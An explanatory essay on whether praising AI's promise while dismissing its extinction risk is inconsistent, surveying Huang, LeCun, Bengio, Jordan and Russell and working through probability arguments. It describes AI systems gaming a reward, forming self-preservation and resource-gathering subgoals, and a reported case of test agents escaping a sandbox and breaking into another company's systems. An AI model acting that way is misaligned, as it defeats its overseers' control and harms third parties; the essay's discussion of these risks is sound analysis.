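# Is it inconsistent to praise AI's promise and dismiss its existential risk?

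## What the dispute is about

Many people who build artificial intelligence (AI), or supply its builders, expect it to transform medicine, science and the economy. Some of them also believe that fears of human extinction from AI are baseless. Critics call this combination of views inconsistent, and some call it a form of denial. The best known of these critics is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.

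Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips power much of today's AI, has publicly praised AI's promise and dismissed its existential risk. In July 2025 he told Fareed Zakaria that AI researchers and scientists would in time "help us essentially cure all disease", which Gizmodo's *The CEO of Nvidia Admits What Everybody Is Afraid of About AI* described as perhaps his most optimistic prediction. A year later, in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), he called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense".

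It is not contradictory in itself to praise AI's promise and dismiss its existential risk, since a powerful thing can also be safe. Critics find the combination odd because both predictions depend on the same ability. To cure all disease, a system would have to discover things about living cells that no person knows, and do it faster than the whole of biomedical research. A system that good could presumably also design a pathogen or evade the people who supervise it. Anyone confident of the cures has therefore already accepted much of the case for extinction risk, and needs a further reason to dismiss it. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang offers two. He compares AI with the car, which grew safer as it improved (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI*). At a conference in September 2026, he also pointed to the tests that a company must run before it releases any product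 (龙, *黄仁勋发声*). The two sides mostly argue about whether reasons of this kind are good enough.

### The terms

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The second part of the definition covers outcomes that people would survive, such as a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow.

*Superintelligence* means an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, a definition close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's. People also use the word more loosely. At the September conference, Huang agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that does most intellectual work as well as people do) had arrived, and added that in some narrow fields superintelligence had too. 龙 writes that Huang's example was the self-driving car, which only has to drive. By Bostrom's definition, such a car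 is not superintelligent, however well it drives. *Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it.

*Capability optimism* is the belief that AI will become very powerful, and *outcome optimism* is the belief that the results will be good on balance. Huang holds both. In the Zakaria interview (CNN, 2025), he predicted that the effects would be "overwhelmingly positive", with some harm on the way. But a person can be sure that AI will become very powerful and still be pessimistic about the results. Someone who expects good results can also want a lot of work on the risk of bad ones, just as people who expect to arrive safely still wear seat belts.

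*Dismissal* therefore goes further than optimism, holding that existential risk from AI is too small or too speculative to deserve serious effort now. Huang makes both claims. In September 2026 he told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030, which is a claim about the size of the risk. The same month the podcaster Ezra Klein asked him about an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes societal collapse. Huang answered that the figure was "not grounded on science", which is a claim about evidence. Hinton partly agrees with it. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, notes that Hinton had called such estimates a "wild guess". But the same objection would also apply to Huang's own figure of zero.

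Huang dismisses existential risk, but he is not careless about safety in general. He calls safety "paramount", Hong writes, and Nvidia released a system in September 2026 to keep AI agents (programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own) from exceeding their authority. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, points out that only weeks before the "0%" he had said AI labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control.

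### Two routes to catastrophe

In the case of misuse, a person uses an AI to cause great harm, and the AI does as it is told. Few people today could make a virus that is both highly contagious and highly lethal, because the work takes training, equipment and usually helpers, any of whom may refuse or report the plan. An AI that could guide a novice through the steps and explain why the last attempt failed would lower that barrier for everyone with access to it. The user may also be a government. Dictators have always depended on large numbers of officials and soldiers who could stop obeying. A regime that used machines for surveillance and propaganda would depend on them less, and might last indefinitely. None of this requires superintelligence or an AI with its own aims.

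The other route is loss of control, which starts from misalignment. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) gives the harmless example of a program that was trained to collect points in a computer race and learned to circle around collecting them instead of finishing. People can correct a program like that, but the worry is about a system that can foresee the correction. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and very hard to reach for a machine that is switched off, so a capable planner has a reason to gather resources and stay on. Researchers call these intermediate aims instrumental subgoals. In Bostrom's thought experiment, a superintelligence told to make paper clips takes over the world's resources to make more of them and treats the people who try to stop it as an obstacle. It needs no malice, only a badly chosen goal and enough ability to overcome their resistance.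 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, rejects the step about survival, arguing that a machine will have no intrinsic desire to preserve itself unless somebody programs one in.

### Four positions

The participants differ on whether AI will be very powerful and whether its existential risk deserves serious effort. Their answers are independent enough to give four positions.

| | The risk deserves serious effort | The risk does not |
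|---|---|---|
| **AI will be very powerful** | Yoshua Bengio | Yann LeCun |
| **It will not, or not soon** | Brookings (with reservations) | Michael I. Jordan |

Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton for their work on neural networks. Bengio thinks that a generally intelligent system would form its own subgoals, and that survival would be the most dangerous. In November 2026 he was still warning of huge dangers (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

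LeCun also expects great things from AI. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google executive, he hopes that AI will help people understand and cure chronic diseases or cancers. He has "no question" that machines will one day match humans in all domains, but he thinks that day is some way off. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he says today's tools will not lead to human-level AI for "quite a while" and calls talk of extinction "extremely destructive". Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he is not worried "at all" that AI will wipe out humanity. In *Learning Abstractions*, he imagines a staff of AI research assistants who may be cleverer than the scientist they work for, while "we will still be their boss". He does not say there what would secure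 this arrangement.

Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and professor emeritus at Berkeley, calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. As he understands Hinton's argument, scientists have worked out how the brain learns, they can reproduce it in silicon and copy it at will, and the copies can pool what they learn until growth becomes exponential. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. He sees AI as an economic and social phenomenon, and thinks a personal assistant that manages your calendar is pleasant enough but hardly the greatest invention in the world.

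No one fits the remaining box exactly. Brookings comes closest. Its July 2025 commentary says general intelligence is far off, but accepts that misalignment is a real problem, that research on it "can and should continue", and that protective measures will become necessary as general intelligence approaches. It also says policymakers should spend most of their energy on more urgent harms, so "serious effort" is a generous description. Part of its reasoning is also out of date, because it found no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician, and such evidence now exists.

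Yes-or-no answers are crude here, mostly because they leave out dates. This makes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus hard to place. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects extinction by 2030, but he sees many real risks in AI and thinks superintelligence will presumably come eventually. He also argues that even a superintelligence with a motive, whenever it arrived, would still need some way to kill every last person, and says he has never seen the people who warn of extinction address that properly.

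The inconsistency charge applies only to LeCun's box, which combines the expectation that AI will be very powerful with dismissal of the risk. Jordan may be wrong about where the technology is going, but his low estimate of the danger is consistent with his low estimate of the machines. Bengio is consistent too, since he expects AI to be powerful and fears it. People can also doubt that AI will be powerful soon and still want some research done in case it is. People in Bengio's box who run AI companies face a separate charge, that they wouldn't be building AI if they believed their own warnings. Huang makes this charge, and says that their warnings make "no sense" to him.

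### From 2014 to late 2026

The worry predates the technology. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". For decades the idea received little attention outside science fiction. The present argument began in 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and Russell wrote a newspaper article with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, while "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

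In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks, circulated an open letter it had drafted, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", at a conference in Puerto Rico. More than 150 people signed at first, among them Hawking, Russell, Elon Musk and the founders of the AI company DeepMind. Tegmark wanted common ground between people who considered superintelligence a grave danger and those, like the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who felt that one-sided press coverage was giving the field a bad name, and the text suited both groups. Its signatories wrote that "the eradication of disease and poverty are not unfathomable", and asked for research on how to get such benefits while avoiding the pitfalls. They treated the size of the potential benefits as a reason to study the danger. A twelve-page annex listed the research,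 including work on how people could keep control of a system they had built wrongly.

Russell's book *Human Compatible* followed in 2019, diagnosing the control problem and replying to colleagues who saw no need to worry. In March 2023, after chatbots had reached the public, the Future of Life Institute published another letter, this time asking AI labs to pause their largest experiments. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, a format proposed by the AI researcher David Krueger. Its signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and named pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. An accompanying note explained that experts still found it hard to speak up about extreme risks, and that the statement should make this easier. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, along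 with more than a hundred other professors of AI and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building the most capable systems. Critics immediately objected that these executives were still paying for AI research, and that a company gains when the public thinks its product is powerful enough to end the world. Others, including people at Human Rights Watch, wanted attention on the harms AI was already causing.

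By late 2026 the capability question looks very different, because AI agents often finish, unaided, software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Between May and July OpenAI tested agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be sealed. Some found a way onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and OpenAI understood what had happened only afterwards. Jordan blames bad engineering. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were leaky. Both may well be right about the engineering, but a system that does what it was asked, with results that nobody wanted, comes very close to the definition of misalignment.

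Warnings now come from inside the AI companies. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who still works there, supported him in a post that Marcus reproduces. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at over 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, though he rated the risk from existing models as low. In its share prospectus that month, Anthropic said AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Huang called the doomsday talk of AI leaders "irresponsible", and President Donald Trump called the idea a hoax.

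## When the two attitudes contradict each other

Critics tend to make the inconsistency charge in a sentence or by analogy, so it is unclear what an optimist would have to give up. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. AI will become powerful enough to bring the promised benefits, such as a cure for every disease.
2. Anything that powerful could cause an existential catastrophe if people misused it or if it were misaligned.
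3. Nobody has shown that AI will escape both misuse and misalignment.
4. So nobody can reasonably dismiss the existential risk from AI.

Huang and other optimists have asserted only the first premise. The contradiction also depends on the claims about danger and safety, which their critics add. If the skills needed to repair a human cell were useless for attacking one, or for anything else that could threaten humanity, people could look forward to the cures and dismiss the risk of extinction. They could also dismiss it if engineers had proved that the system would always obey its operators, and governments had made sure that no operator could turn it against everyone else.

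Optimists' replies fit this scheme. Huang disputes the claim that nobody has shown AI to be safe by pointing to product tests and to cars that grew safer. LeCun disputes the claim about danger, at least from misalignment, because he thinks a machine will have no urge to survive unless somebody programs it in.

That claim depends on what "powerful" means. In the first premise it means able to cure disease, and in the second it means able to do harm that humanity could not stop. If those are different abilities, the argument relies on an ambiguity. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) discusses a shorter argument, whose two premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. The paper defines "extremely powerful" as having the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. This definition removes the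 ambiguity, but someone who predicts a cure for cancer has not yet predicted AI with those capabilities. The paper also notes that the threat need not involve superintelligence, since millions of AIs at roughly human level, in charge of much of the economy and its weapons, might be enough. An optimist who expects millions of AI workers already expects something fairly close to this.

The possibility of misuse makes the second premise easier to accept. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks many people dismiss the danger because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. Nielsen sees the fundamental danger as the power that superintelligence would confer, together with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. If that is right, an optimist who has refuted every rogue-machine scenario has addressed only half of the premise.

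Even if nobody has shown that AI is safe, it doesn't follow that AI is dangerous, so the question is who bears the burden of proof. Cappelen and colleagues want to shift it to the sceptics by asking them how humanity will survive. They find four main ways, which they call survival stories. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If such systems do appear, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable those with goals that would lead them to do so (oversight). Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, replies that the burden lies on neither side. Compelling arguments are hard to provide, whether for a high chance of catastrophe or for survival. This rule seems fairer, since it lets a critic ask an optimist for reasons but doesn't let the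 critic win by default if those reasons are weak.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. People reasonably ignore most of the bad outcomes that nobody has ruled out, so the argument also needs a claim about how likely a catastrophe must be before it deserves effort.

### Three meanings of "inconsistent"

Beliefs are logically inconsistent when they cannot all be true. Praising AI's promise and dismissing its existential risk are consistent in this sense, because AI might cure every disease and harm nobody. To derive a contradiction, a critic would need the premise that extremely powerful AI *will* destroy humanity, which the optimist doesn't believe. Claims of certainty are the exception. Taken literally, Huang's "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030 is incompatible with any admission that something might go fatally wrong by then. But people rarely mean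 zero that literally, so a critic who relies on the literal reading proves little.

Probabilistic inconsistency is less obvious, because each belief can look sensible alone. Someone might put the chance of rain at 80 percent and the chance that rain would cancel the match at 50 percent. That person can't also put the chance of cancellation at 10 percent, because multiplying the first two figures shows that it must be at least 40 percent.

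A double standard concerns what a person accepts as evidence. The forecasts that AI will cure every disease and that it will wipe out humanity are both about machines that nobody has built. A sceptic who rejects the second as speculation, but accepts the first without asking whether it is speculation too, is applying an uneven standard, even if the sceptic's stated probabilities are all consistent with one another. In *Techno-Optimism*, Danaher describes as "in a sense, unassailable" the objection that optimism about future technology is irrational because nobody can predict such technology reliably, but notes that it applies equally to pessimism. Anyone who cites ignorance of the future against the extinction forecast must therefore be less sure of the cures too, unless the evidence for them is better.

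It is sometimes sensible to judge benefits and dangers by different standards. In *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, Bensinger quotes a 2001 example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Cautious builders of a toll bridge assume half the expected traffic when they estimate revenue, but ten times the expected traffic, mostly fifteen-ton trucks, when they decide how strong to make it. Both assumptions protect them from a serious mistake. An AI optimist who is generous about benefits and sceptical about dangers makes the less cautious assumption in both cases.

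### A worked example

For loss of control, the risk is the product of three probabilities:

Risk = P(powerful AI) × P(loss of control, given powerful AI) × P(catastrophe, given both)

Someone who is fairly sure that powerful AI is coming might put the first term at 0.8. If they expect people to keep control of it nine times in ten, the second term is 0.1. If they think losing control would end in catastrophe only one time in ten, the third term is also 0.1. None of these estimates sounds gloomy, but multiplied together they give a 0.008 chance of catastrophe, or 1 in 125.

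An optimist might also put the first term at 0.8 but think the total risk is below 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The product of the other two terms must then be below 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000. Each could be about 1.1 percent, or one could be 10 percent and the other about 0.12 percent. These estimates are coherent, but they need a reason, since there is no record of powerful AIs that shows a failure rate of 1 in 8,000. The reason might be that AI will have no drives of its own, or that engineers will fix each fault as it appears. Calling the risk "speculative" is not enough, because uncertainty about a number doesn't justify making it tiny.

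In 2023, Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, published a scale for the difficulty of aligning AI. It runs from trivial, past the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem in computer science, to impossible. Häggström (2024), in *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI breakthrough*, draws from it the advice to spread one's belief over the whole scale, since nobody knows how hard alignment is. To put the risk below 1 in 10,000, an optimist who expects alignment to succeed because it is easy has to place nearly all of that belief at the trivial end.

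A calculation by Cappelen and colleagues shows where praise for AI's promise makes its existential risk harder to dismiss. They treat the four survival stories as layers of safety, all of which must fail before AI destroys humanity. They estimate each layer's chance of failure, assuming the earlier ones have failed, and multiply the results. If each layer has a 90 percent chance of holding, the risk is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.0001, which is the sort of figure people use to dismiss a risk. But two of the layers, a scientific barrier and a worldwide ban, work by preventing powerful AI from existing. Someone who thinks powerful AI is 80 percent likely to be built has given up most of that protection. With the same 90 percent confidence in alignment and in oversight, the risk comes to 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.008, which is eighty times higher. Many of the common reasons for not worrying about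 AI are reasons to think it will disappoint, so people who promise that it will cure diseases can't use them.

Cappelen and colleagues consider 90 percent confidence in every layer inappropriate, given the difficulties they find with each. With 50 percent confidence in each layer, the risk is 6.25 percent, and with 10 percent confidence it is about 66 percent. The risk at 10 percent confidence is 6,561 times the risk at 90 percent, although each layer is only nine times as likely to fail. The calculation is therefore better for checking whether a person's views are consistent than for estimating the actual risk. For example, someone who gives the two barriers to powerful AI a combined 80 percent chance of holding needs 75 percent confidence that alignment or oversight will work to keep the risk under 5 percent. An optimist who thinks powerful AI is 80 percent likely would need about 94 percent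 confidence to stay under the same limit. These figures cover the next few thousand years, so they are not directly comparable to Huang's zero for 2030.

Such a product also leaves out some possibilities. Dung observes that multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one route to disaster gives a lower bound on the total risk, because there may be other routes. The three-term formula, for instance, omits misuse. Multiplying the probabilities that the known safeguards fail gives an upper bound, because humanity might survive in a way nobody listed. For example, rival superhuman AIs might hold each other in check so that none could take over. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their estimate is an upper bound but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. Someone who has considered illness, a better party and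 a cancelled babysitter may have missed a reason the friend would stay away, but probably not a very likely one.

### How small a risk can be and still deserve effort

Suppose the optimist calculates a 0.008 (1 in 125) chance of extinction and accepts it. Dismissing the risk could still be reasonable if that chance were too small to matter. The usual way to judge this is to multiply the probability by the size of the loss. With about eight billion people alive, a 1 in 125 chance of extinction corresponds to 64 million expected deaths, and the optimist's 1 in 10,000 corresponds to 800,000, not counting anyone who would have lived later. By this measure, even the lower probability would justify a good deal of research, provided that the research did some good.

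This reasoning is flawed because it works for almost any probability above zero, and so would commit people to guarding against every far-fetched route to extinction. Bensinger thinks disaster from AI is very likely, but still declines to argue this way. If the risk were very unlikely, Bensinger writes, it should not get major attention, since other technologies and other threats to civilisation would compete for that attention. Bensinger's complaint is about people who are moderately worried but act as though their worry were negligible. On this view, most of the argument is about how probable disaster is, and a person who puts the probability at 0.008 is in a grey area.

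The precautionary principle doesn't settle the matter either. Under the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's version, which Cappelen and colleagues quote, decision-makers should avoid policies with "a suitable likelihood of a very serious harm". But the optimist and the critic disagree about what likelihood is suitable. The danger may also build up gradually, with no single new model raising the probability by much. A developer can then truthfully say of each release that it did not cross the threshold.

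Timing also matters, because dismissing the risk means thinking that it does not deserve serious effort *now*. A person can coherently put the long-run risk at 0.008 and want to leave the work to people who will know more. Those who expect powerful AI late in the century have a decent case for waiting, but Huang does not, because he says that general intelligence has already arrived. Some people would accept the risk for the sake of the cures and the growth, but they are not dismissing it, because they have weighed it against those benefits.

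### Which optimism lowers the risk

So far the optimist has been someone who believes that AI will be powerful. A person can be 99 percent sure of that and consistently put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent or at 90 percent. Optimism about the outcome, however, does limit how high the risk can be. If a good outcome and an existential catastrophe exclude each other, their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so someone who is 99 percent confident of a good outcome can put the risk no higher than 1 percent. In this sense strong outcome optimism does imply low risk, and a critic who treats the two as contradictory has misunderstood the position. But a risk of 1 percent would still be a hundred times the 1 in 10,000 at which people might feel free to forget about it.

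The ceiling depends on how strong the optimism is. Danaher defines a techno-optimist as someone who believes that good outweighs bad in the world, or will do so, and that technology is a large part of the reason. Danaher sorts the forms of this view by how much good outweighs bad, how certain that is and how much technology contributes. The last column of this table adds the highest risk of catastrophe compatible with each form.

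| Form of optimism | How far the good prevails | How sure the optimist is | Risk it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | By a long distance | Certain | None |
| Moderate | By a moderate distance | More likely than not | Anything below 50% |
| Weak | Marginally | It is possible | Anything below 100% |

Only the strong form of optimism leads directly to dismissing existential risk, and Danaher concludes that that form is not intellectually defensible. A moderate optimist, who thinks things will probably turn out well, could still put the chance of extinction at 30 percent.

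Good outcomes from AI don't rule out catastrophe. AI might cure every disease in the 2030s and cause a catastrophe in the 2050s, so a person can be confident about the cures and still expect the catastrophe. Someone who would accept a small chance of extinction for a large chance of paradise might also call AI "good on balance" while rating the risk quite high. Some existential catastrophes would leave people better off than they are today. A permanent worldwide dictatorship with excellent health care might be better than the present by several measures, but it would still be a drastic and permanent loss of what humanity could have had. Königs, in a discussion note on Danaher's paper, prefers to define techno-optimism as the belief that technology makes the world better, and optimism in that sense is compatible with such a catastrophe.

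Optimism about AI's outcomes is not a reason to think the risk is low. According to Danaher, an optimist has to defend a view of what the facts are or will be and of which values to judge them by, and then show that by those values the good probably prevails and that technology plays a key role in this. The chance of catastrophe is one of those facts, so an optimist must estimate it before concluding that things will probably go well. Citing that conclusion as evidence that the chance is small would be circular. Huang's prediction of "overwhelmingly positive" effects is consistent with his low estimate of the danger, but it gives nobody else a reason to share that estimate.

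Häggström, who writes about AI risk, distinguishes optimism as a bias from the belief that things will go well. In 2017 Häggström called both optimism and pessimism distortions of the evidence. In that sense, a person who gives AI a 99 percent chance of going well need not be an optimist, because the evidence might support that number. The size of Huang's or LeCun's numbers alone therefore can't show that either is biased. Häggström also described a "rational" optimism. People who have it hold a well-calibrated view of the future and its uncertainties, and they act on the assumption that the chances of a good future may depend on what people do.

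Danaher ends up defending a similar view. Studies of patients with HIV and breast cancer found that those with positive beliefs about their own ability to do well tended to have better outcomes, and one suggested explanation is that they did more to protect their health. The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti, whose theory Danaher adapts from individuals to humanity as a whole, adds that people have to make realistic plans and act on them, because believing that everything will be fine and sitting back doesn't help. An optimist of this kind thinks that humanity can steer AI towards good results if it chooses the right goals and builds the right institutions, and therefore wants people to do that work. This optimism is hard to combine with dismissing existential risk, at least for anyone who thinks that catastrophe is one of the outcomes to avoid.

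Häggström also asks which mistake would be worse. Too much optimism could lead decision-makers to push ahead with unsafe technology, and too much pessimism could make people give up. The pessimism that worries Häggström most is about cooperation. A company or country that believes its rivals will never hold back has less reason to hold back itself, so the belief can be self-fulfilling.

### What an optimist expects to believe later

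A person's credences also have to fit together over time. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2023) describes a pattern he had seen in other people and in himself. People try a new AI model, are impressed, and become much more worried about extinction. This makes sense if the progress surprised them, but if they had expected it, they had no new evidence and should already have been that worried.

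A person's credence today should equal the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who thinks they are equally likely to put the risk at 20 percent or at 2 percent in five years should put it at 11 percent today. If they say 2 percent, they are ignoring the equal chance that they will later say 20 percent.

People can sometimes predict which way they will change their minds without being inconsistent, although many people conclude otherwise. In Carlsmith's example, someone is 80 percent sure that a future model will be "scary smart". They would put the risk of catastrophe at 50 percent if it is and at 10 percent if it isn't, which makes 42 percent now. They will probably become more worried, rising from 42 to 50, but there is a 20 percent chance that they will fall to 10, so the average of their possible future estimates is still 42.

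People go wrong when they don't imagine the future vividly enough. Carlsmith supposes that the same person, with the model still years away, feels little alarm and guesses a 20 percent risk of catastrophe if it turns out scary smart, which lowers their overall estimate to 18 percent. They agree that, if it does turn out that way, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe (assuming somebody could collect). This looks like a good deal, because at 20 percent the ticket would be worth $20. Then the model arrives, as smart as they had thought likely, and seeing it raises their estimate to 50 percent. They now have to sell for $30 a ticket they value at $50. Carlsmith admits to a version of this mistake. In an earlier report, he had put the risk by 2070 at 5 percent and the chance of suitably advanced AI by then at 65 percent. Together these implied that, faced with machines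 that outstripped humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he would be about 92 percent sure that all would be well. He realised he would be much more frightened than that.

People who praise AI's promise already expect powerful AI, so its arrival alone should raise their estimate of the risk only slightly. Carlsmith illustrates this with a comparison borrowed from the researcher Katja Grace. Someone in a boat thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10 percent chance that any waterfall would be deadly, so they put their risk of dying at 8 percent. If the waterfall is confirmed, the risk rises to 10 percent. An optimist who sees an 80 percent chance of powerful AI and a 0.8 percent existential risk from it should likewise raise that risk to 1 percent when powerful AI arrives. If they can imagine putting the risk at 20 percent that day, with no other bad news, then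 their current estimate of 0.8 percent is too low.

The rule also limits how small a credence can be if it might later grow. If a credence has a chance *q* of growing to *x* times its present size, the expected future credence is at least *q* times *x* times the present one. Since the expected future credence cannot exceed the present one, *q* can be at most 1/*x*. Nobody should think it more than 50 percent likely that their credence will double, or more than 10 percent likely that it will grow tenfold. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate of the risk, 0.00002 percent, or one in five million. A person with that credence should see at most a 0.01 percent chance of ever reaching 0.2 percent. In a June 2023 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk*, he asked listeners to imagine a model that solved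 Millennium Prize problems, a set of seven famous mathematical problems. If they thought this had a one in a thousand chance of happening, and would put the risk at 1 percent after seeing it, their credence already had to be at least one in 100,000.

Carlsmith qualifies this argument because fear at close range can mislead. A nervous flyer's estimate of the chance of a crash rises as soon as the plane takes off, but the flyer should not adopt the higher estimate in advance. When somebody's estimate does jump, the old one may have been wrong, and Carlsmith would rather people said "oops" than defended it for consistency. He more than doubled his own 5 percent estimate soon after publishing it. The constraint applies equally to pessimists. Anyone who is 99.99 percent sure of doom should see at most a 1 percent chance that their confidence will ever fall to 99 percent.

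All of this assumes that people have credences to compare. Thorstad doubts that estimating AI risk makes good methodological sense. A commenter on Bensinger's post suspects that many machine-learning researchers have nothing like a probability of extinction in mind, and that their survey answers mean very little. A sceptic who refuses to give any number can't be shown to have made an arithmetical mistake. But if the same person is confident that AI will cure every disease, they are still applying a double standard, because to be consistent they would have to refuse to estimate the odds of that too.

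## Russell's analogies and the remarks they answer

Russell makes the inconsistency charge mostly by analogy. In October 2019 he published *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, adapted from a chapter of *Human Compatible*. He complains there that AI researchers have put a great deal of effort into "various forms of denial" instead of thinking hard about superintelligence. He then goes through well-known people's remarks about the risk and answers most of them with a comparison.

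Russell spends little time on some remarks, such as the claim that superhuman AI is nothing to worry about because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. He answers the more serious ones by applying their reasoning to a familiar case, where it leads to an absurd result. The Slate Star Codex reviewer calls this technique "proving too much" in *Book Review*. It is a good way to expose a bad argument, but it can't show that the conclusion is false, since people often defend true conclusions with bad arguments.

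### The cancer biologists

Every five years the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project, asks a panel of experts where AI stands. The first panel reported in September 2016. AI100's *Overview* lists seventeen authors, among them Etzioni and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. They predicted that AI would make driving safer, help children learn and extend people's lives. They also wrote that, unlike in the films, there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

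Russell found it surprising to hear this from AI researchers. He compares them to eminent cancer biologists who suddenly admit that they never believed in a cure. The biologists stand for the AI researchers, and the cure for human-level or superhuman AI, which Russell regards as the field's long-term goal. He adds that the panel gave no argument, and asks what evidence could show that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms a human brain. (He suspects tribalism.)

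The comparison works against anyone who presents general AI as the goal when raising money but as a fantasy when somebody mentions danger. It fits the panel less well, because the panel described AI systems as specialised, with each application needing years of its own research, and found no "general purpose" AI among the approaches it considered. A biologist can work on treating leukaemia while saying that there will never be a single cure for cancer. Russell would reply that AI research doesn't divide up like that. He told Fortson, a journalist at The Times of London, that it is "completely false" to say a Go program or a tumour detector has no connection with general-purpose AI.

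The panel's word "possible" is harder to defend. Digital Trends' *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won't try to kill us* reported a milder line, that AI posed no "imminent threat to humanity". The panel could judge that because it had studied a typical North American city over the next fifteen years, but such a study has no bearing on what is possible at any date. Tegmark told a reporter, in a 2016 story that gotcha! reposted, that some AI researchers viewed the claim as "too pessimistic". That description is accurate, because the panel was reassuring people about the danger by being pessimistic about the technology.

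Russell answers people who say "never" with a historical example. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than a day later, Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The example is a good reason not to rest humanity's safety on an eminent scientist's doubts, but it is weak evidence that any particular doubt is wrong, because people rarely retell the cases in which the sceptic was right.

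### The asteroid and the move to Mars

Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Russell takes Ng to mean that the problem is too far off to worry about. He replies that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, people would start work on a defence at once rather than wait until 2068, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take to develop.

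The impact stands for the arrival of superintelligence, and the defence for a way of controlling it. When to begin work depends on both when superintelligence will arrive and how long the control problem will take to solve. Suppose someone in 2019 was certain that superintelligence would arrive in 2069, and thought the control problem had a three in four chance of taking 20 years to solve and a one in four chance of taking 50. If they waited until 2049 to begin, they would have a one in four chance of being too late. Only someone confident that the problem can be solved quickly can safely treat a distant arrival date as a reason to wait.

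Russell has since made the same argument more pessimistically. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, he distinguishes the moment when people lose control of AI from the earlier moment when too little time remains to solve the control problem. The earlier moment is much harder to notice, and Russell says most of the people he talks to think it has already passed.

The asteroid analogy does show that a problem can be far off and still worth working on now. But Russell's asteroid is certain to hit, on a date that astronomers have calculated. Starting early is also especially useful with asteroids, because a small push many years before impact moves the rock as far off course as a huge push near the end. Early work on AI may be wasted if the machines turn out to be different in kind from the ones researchers had in mind. A defender of Ng could therefore say that in 2015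 or 2019 nobody knew enough about superintelligence to work on it well. Russell's analogy doesn't rebut that objection, though not knowing what the machines will be like is also a reason to expect that learning to control them will take a long time.

Russell also objects that Ng's Mars comparison sounds convincing partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while companies and governments are spending enormous sums on making AI more capable. He suggests a better comparison, a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat on arrival. This corrects a real flaw in Ng's version, but it assumes something Ng might not grant. Everyone knows that people would die on Mars without a supply of air, whereas the two sides disagree about whether a superintelligence would be fatal without special preparations.

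### Etzioni's survey

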